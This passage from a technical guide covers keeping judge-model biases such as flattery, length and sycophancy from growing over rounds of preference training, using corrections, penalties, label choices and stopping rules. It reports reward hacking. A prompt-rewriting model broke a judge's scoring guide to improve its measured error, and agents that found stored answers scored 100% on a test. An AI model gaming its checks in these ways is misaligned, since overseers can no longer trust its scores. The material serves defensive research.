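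Zhou and colleagues' training data were not quite as pure. For biases such as flattery, length and formatting, they started with a pair of answers, one better and one worse, and had GPT-4o write more bad answers that contained subtle mistakes but prominently displayed the feature. They then trained a reward model to score the good answer above all the bad ones at once. They used reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes its verdicts, rewarding it for choosing correctly.

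| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong, without the new data | With the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained to write verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% |

Before any training, Qwen2.5 7B changed 26.9% of its correct verdicts, so ordinary training as a judge accounted for part of that improvement.

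The retrained judges showed signs of overcorrecting. In most of the test pairs, the researchers had shifted the unwanted feature to the worse answer. A judge that ignored the feature should have done about equally well before and after this change. The retrained Qwen reward model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs but 80.5% of the altered ones, and the other two judges also did better on the altered pairs. The judges may have learned to penalize the features, or filtering may have made the altered pairs easier.

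Overcorrection is likely because the feature appears so prominently in the bad answers in the training data. A developer could guard against it by adding the feature to the good answer in half of the pairs and to the bad answer in the other half, so that the feature doesn't predict which answer is better.

Separating style from quality is hard even when generating the data. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to write an attractively formatted but worse reply to a user who wanted to argue. Instead, it wrote a well-organised guide to debating that was more useful than the answer meant to be better. The researchers' automatic check removed this pair, and 11.9% of the generated data overall.

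Too much of this data also made the judge less accurate. With one specially made pair for every four ordinary ones, the judge that writes verdicts agreed with the correct labels on 60.7% of RMB, a general benchmark. With equal numbers of each, agreement fell to 53.2%, and the judge was no less biased.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. The judge first learned to follow a rubric, then learned from pairs of verdicts in which the worse one was biased by answer order, length or formatting. Finally, it was rewarded for reaching the same conclusion whether it scored answers singly or compared them. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, the one aimed at bias, agreement still reached 75.7%. But agreement is a poor measure of bias, so these results don't show how much length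 or position bias the second stage removed.

Both of these teams tested their judges only on static benchmarks. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an earlier paper, went as far as policy training. It found a correlation of .53 between length and score in a standard reward model. The researchers trained reward models to rely less on length and used them in PPO, and they report that the resulting policies kept or improved their reasoning and knowledge. This is encouraging for a single training run, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained over several rounds would learn to exploit the remaining weaknesses.

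### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces the errors specific to each judge, but not the errors they share. Suppose all judges overrate flattery by 0.3, and each also has an individual bias that varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.4. In a five-judge average, the individual part has a standard deviation of 0.4/√5, or 0.18. The shared part stays at 0.3 however many judges are averaged. In the running example, this shared bias alone raises flattery from 20% to 67% in five rounds.

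Current judges often make the same errors. All eleven judges that scored Sunkavalli's English essays were harsher than the human raters on all four sets, and their average score was too low by about 19% of the scoring range. Zhou and colleagues found length bias, which doesn't cancel in preference pairs, in all 18 judges they tested.

The developer should put the judges' scores on a common scale before averaging them. Otherwise the judge that spreads its scores most widely has the most influence. Every judge also has to score every answer to a prompt, so that each judge's severity still cancels out when the answers are compared.

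Over several rounds, changing judges can be as effective as adding them. A fixed panel of five has the same leftover individual bias every round, so the total grows linearly. If the developer instead uses a different single judge each round, the individual biases partly cancel. Over five rounds, the expected spread in the total individual bias is the same for both arrangements, but changing judges requires only a fifth of the judging. The fixed panel still has less noise within each round, and neither arrangement reduces the bias that all the judges share.

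Earlier work combined reward models instead of prompted judges. Coste and colleagues compared the plain average of their five models' scores with the two cautious rules mentioned earlier, which were the lowest score and an average lowered for disagreement:

score = average − λ × variance

Suppose four of the models give an answer 3 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 8, while all five give a second answer 3.5. Averaging chooses the first answer because the mistake raises its average to 4.0. Taking the lowest score gives the first answer 3, and the third rule, with λ at 0.5 and a variance of 4, gives it 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. The second answer gets 3.5 under both of these cautious rules, so both choose it.

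This is roughly what happened when the researchers had the reward models pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With noisy training labels, averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. All three rules beat a single reward model, with final scores up to about 75% higher. In PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty.

Taking the lowest score suits models that share a scale, as these five did. In a panel of prompted judges that differ widely in severity, it would mostly return the harshest judge's score. Neither this rule nor a variance penalty removes a bias that all the models share. If all five score an answer half a point too high, the lowest score rises by half a point and the variance stays the same.

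## Changing the training loop to limit bias growth

Suppose the developer's correction cuts the judge's flattery bonus from 0.5 points to 0.1. With β still at 0.71 and a reference model that resets each round, flattery grows by 0.14 log-odds a round instead of 0.7. Changing the training loop can slow this growth further. Some changes slow everything the policy learns, including what it should learn, while others affect only one feature.

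### Keeping the original reference model

Keeping the original reference, as calculated earlier, stops flattery at 33% with the uncorrected judge. With the corrected judge, flattery stops at 22%.

A strong penalty towards the base model stops useful habits from growing, as well as biases. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that such a penalty limits how much the policy can improve, whereas a policy whose reference is periodically reset can keep improving until it reaches the optimum. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs on reasoning tasks, the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. But a reset removes the limit on whatever the judge rewards, including its biases, so the case for resetting depends on how good the judge is.

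The penalty also has to be strong enough. Suppose a policy stops giving plain answers and keeps its flattering ones in their original proportions. Its KL distance from a reference model that flatters 20% of the time is log 5, or 1.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16 points, while the judge's uncorrected bonus raises the average score by 0.4. At β = 0.71 the penalty is 1.1 points, which outweighs that increase. *ARMOR* (2026) explains why the penalty can be so small. It applies when the policy gives answers that the reference would rarely give, but not when the policy drops answers that the reference would often give. In the same experiments, an extreme penalty suppressed the instability but also stopped learning.

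A fixed reference also preserves its original faults. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a version of DPO that removes the annotators' shared preference for some attribute, measured relative to the reference. In one test, the reference model signed with a woman's name 46.5% of the time, and the corrected policy did so 49% of the time, still short of 50%. In the running example, staying close to the original model does not lower its 20% share of flattering answers.

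Moving the reference part of the way towards the latest policy is a compromise, but *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that such a loop can oscillate indefinitely if preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A judge that compares pairs can have circular preferences, but a reward model can't, because it gives each answer one score.

### Restarting from the original weights

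*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tested two ways of running iterated DPO on Qwen3 4B, a small model that the researchers had given an unusual persona. The persona's traits grew stronger when each round continued from the latest model, but the two traits shown, misanthropy and a belief in being lucky, did not grow when each round restarted from the initial model.

Each round used its starting model as the reference, so restarting from the original model also reset the reference to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the restart or the reference reset stopped the growth. Restarting also doesn't protect against a bias strong enough to take over within one round, as happened in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

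A policy that restarts each round has to relearn what it learned in the last one. Wolf and colleagues found restarting the most reliable choice, but they note that it limits what continued training could achieve. Restarting makes most sense when the judge improves between rounds, because the new policy can learn from the better judge without first unlearning the old judge's mistakes.

### Reusing old preference pairs

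The developer can also mix earlier preference pairs into each round. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in a self-judging loop in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They started with models already trained with DPO and scored new answers by how much more likely DPO had made them. Each round used 9,600 pairs, some new and some from the original DPO dataset. With Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, they tried taking 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pairs from the original dataset, and 50% gave the best length-controlled win rate.

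Continuing to train Zephyr on old pairs alone did not sustain its improvement. Its win rate rose from 12.7% to 13.4% in the first round, then fell to 5.0% in the second.

The old pairs also didn't stop length from growing. Chosen answers in the new pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, while the old dataset had almost no such difference. After one round without length correction, answers averaged 2,570 characters when all the pairs were new and 2,600 when half were old. The win rate was higher with the old pairs, at 15.9% against 13.3%. So the old pairs seem to have protected quality without slowing the growth in length, at least in this one round. They can also bring back any bias in the old labels.

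### Mixing in human-written answers

Training on human-written answers moves the policy towards the way people write. Ferbach and colleagues proved that including enough original data in every round keeps the policy within a fixed distance of its starting point. We can use the running example to see what smaller amounts might do.

Suppose each new policy imitates a mixture in which half the answers are human-written and the other half come from the policy that an ideal round with the uncorrected judge would produce. If 20% of the human-written answers are flattering, the share of flattering answers from the policy rises from 20% to 27%, 31% and 34% over three rounds, and levels off at about 37%. If only a fifth of the mixture is human-written, the share levels off at about 70%.

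Training the policy to imitate human-written answers requires people to spend time writing them. It can also make the policy's answers worse if the policy already writes better than the people the developer can hire.

### What it costs to slow everything

Suppose the policy also has a useful habit, such as checking the user's figures. It initially appears in 20% of answers, as flattery does, and the judge correctly gives it half a point. The table shows how common each habit would be after three ideal rounds.

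| Change | Flattery | Checking figures |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the reference reset each round | 67% | 67% |
| β five times as large | 28% | 28% |
| Original reference kept | 33% | 33% |
| Half the data human-written, with both habits at 20% | 34% | 34% |
| Four-fifths of the judge's flattery bonus removed | 28% | 67% |
| Four-fifths of the bonus removed and original reference kept | 22% | 33% |

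The penalty treats half a point for flattery the same as half a point for checking figures. Changes that slow all learning therefore reduce real improvement along with bias, and only a correction aimed at flattery can reduce one without the other. Training on human-written answers is a partial exception, because if the writers check figures more often than the policy does, the policy would learn to check them more often.

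Slowing all changes to the model still makes sense when the developer doesn't know which biases the judge has. Correcting for flattery doesn't address an unsuspected preference for responses that mention goblins, whereas keeping the model close to a fixed reference limits the growth of both biases.

### Choosing which labels to buy

Sending people only the pairs in which the judge chose flattery would create a new bias, even though human labels are most valuable where the judge is wrong. Suppose 1,000 pairs each have one flattering and one plain answer of equal quality, and the uncorrected judge picks the flattering answer in 620. If people with no preference about tone relabel only those 620, they will reverse about half, and the flattering answer will be preferred in about 310 of the 1,000 pairs. The labels would then have a bias of 0.8 log-odds against flattery, larger than the original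 bias of 0.5 in its favour.

The developer should instead choose which pairs to relabel without looking at the judge's verdict. If people relabel a random 500 of the 1,000 mixed pairs, flattery wins 560 of the 1,000 and the bias falls from 0.5 to 0.24. This is expensive because a round of 10,000 pairs has about 3,200 mixed pairs, and people would have to relabel 1,600 of them.

*RLTHF* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to find mistakes in a language model's labels. It fits a reward model to the labels and automatically reverses those that conflict with it most strongly. People review some of the pairs with slightly weaker conflicts, where a mistake is less certain. This should work well for scattered mistakes, but the reward model will also learn any consistent bias, so the labels that look most wrong may be the ones that correctly preferred a plain answer.

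The developer also needs some labels on randomly chosen pairs to measure how biased the judge is overall. Pairs chosen because the judge and people seem likely to disagree would overstate the bias. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that statistical corrections for a biased judge typically rely on a random sample.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on labels from the people who wrote the prompts, because those people share any mistaken beliefs in the prompts. Nobody has tested this, but having someone else label the answers takes little extra effort.

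### Pairing short good answers with long bad ones

The meta-judge experiment by Wu and colleagues included a rule that uses length to choose between answers with similar scores. The policy writes seven answers, and a setting, ρ (rho), controls how close two scores must be to count as similar. With ρ at 0.1, answers in the top 10% of the score range count as good, and answers in the bottom 10% count as bad. The rule pairs the shortest good answer with the longest bad one.

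For example:

| Answer | Score | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.5 | 1,900 |
| C | 4.1 | 1,400 |
| D | 3.6 | 2,000 |
| E | 3.1 | 2,400 |
| F | 2.7 | 1,700 |
| G | 2.6 | 1,200 |

The scores span 2 points. With ρ at 0, the rule pairs the highest score, A, with the lowest, G, and the chosen answer is 1,400 characters longer. With ρ at 0.1, A and B count as good and F and G as bad. The rule pairs B with F, and the chosen answer is only 200 characters longer. With ρ at 0.3, C also counts as good and E as bad. The rule pairs C with E, and the chosen answer is 1,000 characters shorter.

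The score gap also shrinks, from 2.0 points to 1.8 and then 1.0. The rule guarantees a gap of at least (1 − 2ρ) times the range, which is 40% of the range at ρ = 0.3 and zero at ρ = 0.5. A large ρ can therefore bring back the problem of near-ties.

Wu and colleagues tried different settings in the fourth round of their self-rewarding loop, which had no meta-judge. The first row gives the results before that round.

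| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three rounds | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
| ρ = 0 | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Discard answers over 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

The rule clearly controlled length. With only 805 prompts, the first three length-controlled win rates for the fourth round are too close to rank with confidence. Simply discarding long answers did worse on both win rates than the previous round.

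No single value of ρ works everywhere, so a developer has to choose it again when the judge changes. In the loop with the meta-judge, answers grew from 2,064 to 2,127 characters even at ρ = 0.3, and it took ρ = 0.4 to bring them down to 2,003.

Chen and colleagues balanced length differently, by subtracting a fixed amount per character from each score. They searched for the amount that made chosen and rejected answers equally long on average. In a round without old pairs, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the amount shortened the answers to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. Moving the penalty from the scores into the training loss wouldn't avoid this risk, because both approaches give the same ideal policy, as *Reward Bias Substitution* explains for one such method.

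Both methods could work for flattery if the developer had a way to detect it. The developer could pick a plain answer from the good ones as the chosen response and a flattering answer from the bad ones as the rejected response, or adjust the scores until flattery was equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a penalty for one particular failure, agreeing with a user's false claim. The corrected score is

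score − λ × agreement

where agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. To find λ (lambda), let W₁ and W₀ again be the averages of e^(score/β) for answers with and without the feature, which here is agreement. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−λ/β), so one ideal round gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (W₁/W₀) × e^(−λ/β)

The odds stay the same when the last two factors multiply to one, which happens at

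λ = β × log(W₁/W₀)

If W₁ is smaller than W₀, agreement would fall anyway and λ is zero.

This is the smallest correction in the sense that, of all the policies that don't raise agreement, it gives the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced. The proof splits any policy's KL distance from the unpenalised solution into three parts:

- its distance from the penalised policy
- the penalised policy's own distance from the unpenalised solution
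- λ/β × (original share of agreement − this policy's share)

The second part is the same for every policy. The other two parts can't be negative for a policy that doesn't raise agreement, and both are zero for the penalised policy. So no other policy that meets the condition is closer than the penalised one.

Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to an answer's score for agreeing with a false claim, and agreeing answers deserve 0.3 less than corrections. If the scores are otherwise alike, the penalty λ is 0.2, which only holds the rate of agreement steady. To make agreement less common, as an unbiased judge would have, a developer has to subtract the full 0.5.

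The gap between the average scores doesn't always determine λ. Suppose β is 1, half the agreeing answers score 2, the other half score −1, and every correction scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but λ is 0.86 because the high-scoring answers contribute most of W₁.

To use the penalty, the developer has to label which prompts contain a false claim and which answers endorse it. A separate λ for every prompt would take too many samples, so the paper also gives a version with one λ for all such prompts. That holds average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The labels could come from a judge model, a small classifier or a probe on the policy's internal activations. Any of these will make mistakes that the policy may learn to exploit.

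The researchers did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing the best of several answers. No one has yet tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more quality than a cruder one.

### Checks that the judge can't overrule

Rules written in ordinary code can catch failures that a judge misses or rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using such rules in systems where one language model rewrites another's instructions to earn higher scores. In an early version, a rewrite replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently gave every item a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and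 the program selected the broken prompt as the best.

Wahi's later system uses code to test each rewrite before a model reviews it. The code limits the number of edits and examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output still has the right format. The reviewer can't approve a rewrite that fails these tests. If a rewrite passes, the system runs it and reverses the change if the results get worse. Some test sets also include a question that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Agents that had found stored answers scored 100% on one set of 47 questions, compared with 68% when they had no access to files.

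Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of rewriting. Six involved changes that the reviewing model had approved but that made results worse, one of which lowered the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count also includes the placeholder, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Wahi did not run a comparison without the checks, and most test sets had fewer than 20 cases.

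The checks take almost no compute, but running the tests takes a lot. In one round, diagnosing, rewriting and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens, while evaluation took 45 million. Fixed rules also catch only problems that someone wrote a rule for, and they can block good changes. The code rejected two changes because it allowed fewer examples than the rewriting model's instructions did.

Wahi's systems changed prompts rather than weights, but similar rules would suit preference training. The training code can discard verdicts it can't parse instead of giving them a default score. It can also block a training round if the chosen answers are much longer or more flattering than the rejected ones, and restore the previous policy if accuracy on held-out questions falls.

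### How many rounds to allow

Before training, the developer can set a limit on a feature and convert it into a budget for the total rise in log-odds. If flattery may rise from 20% to 30%, its log-odds may rise from −1.39 to −0.85, a budget of 0.54. The uncorrected judge adds 0.7 a round, so it would exceed the budget in the first round. At 0.14 a round, three rounds would add 0.42 and bring flattery to 28%, and a fourth would take it just over 30%.

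The answer depends heavily on how well the developer knows the step. The 0.14 comes from a remaining bonus of 0.1, which an audit measures only approximately:

| Pairs in the audit | 95% range for the step | Rounds allowed at the high end | Rounds allowed at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.13 to 0.41 | 1 | No limit |
| 1,600 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 1 | Practically no limit |
| 10,000 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 2 | 6 |

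A cautious developer plans for the high end of the range, so even 10,000 pairs justify only two rounds, and few developers could afford to have people rate that many pairs as equally good. Running one round and measuring the change is cheaper and needs only a reliable detector. Checking 10,000 of the policy's answers before the round and 10,000 after it gives a range of about 0.07 to 0.21 for the step.

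After each round, the developer takes the top of the 95% range for the measured share of flattering answers, adds one more expected step, and continues only if the result is below 30%. After two rounds at 0.14, the share is 25%. With 1,000 answers measured, the top of the range is 27.5% and another step would raise it to 30.4%, so training stops. With 10,000 answers, the top is 25.7% and another step would raise it to 28.5%, so training continues for a third round and then stops.

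The expected step has to be estimated from the latest measurements, because the judge's bias may be growing. If each step is 30% larger than the last, three rounds would use 0.56, which is more than the 0.54 available, so only two rounds are safe.

### A checklist for the running example

1. Before training, set the limit at 30% flattering answers and record the budget of 0.54. Choose the test prompts and keep them out of training.
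2. Correct the judge's flattery bonus and repeat the feature audit. If the expected step is still near 0.7, don't start.
3. Keep the original model as the reference. If useful habits stop improving while flattery is well under the limit, allow a reset and expect another step of flattery.
4. Have one version of the judge score every answer to a prompt, in both orders if it compares pairs. Discard verdicts that the code can't read.
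5. Choose pairs with the length rule, starting with ρ at 0.1. Check that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long, and that flattery is about equally common in both.
6. Label the prompts that contain a user's mistake and apply the agreement penalty to them. The specimen audit found that the judge gives some weight to the user's opinion.
7. Have people who didn't write the prompts relabel a random sample of the pairs that mix flattering and plain answers. Include some older pairs in the training data.
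8. Train for one round, then check 10,000 answers to the test prompts for flattery and a set of held-out questions for accuracy. Have people compare matched pairs of old and new answers.
9. If accuracy has fallen or flattery is over 30%, go back to the previous policy and work on the judge.
10. Otherwise, recalculate the step and apply the stopping rule. Don't raise the limit because the judge's scores are still improving.
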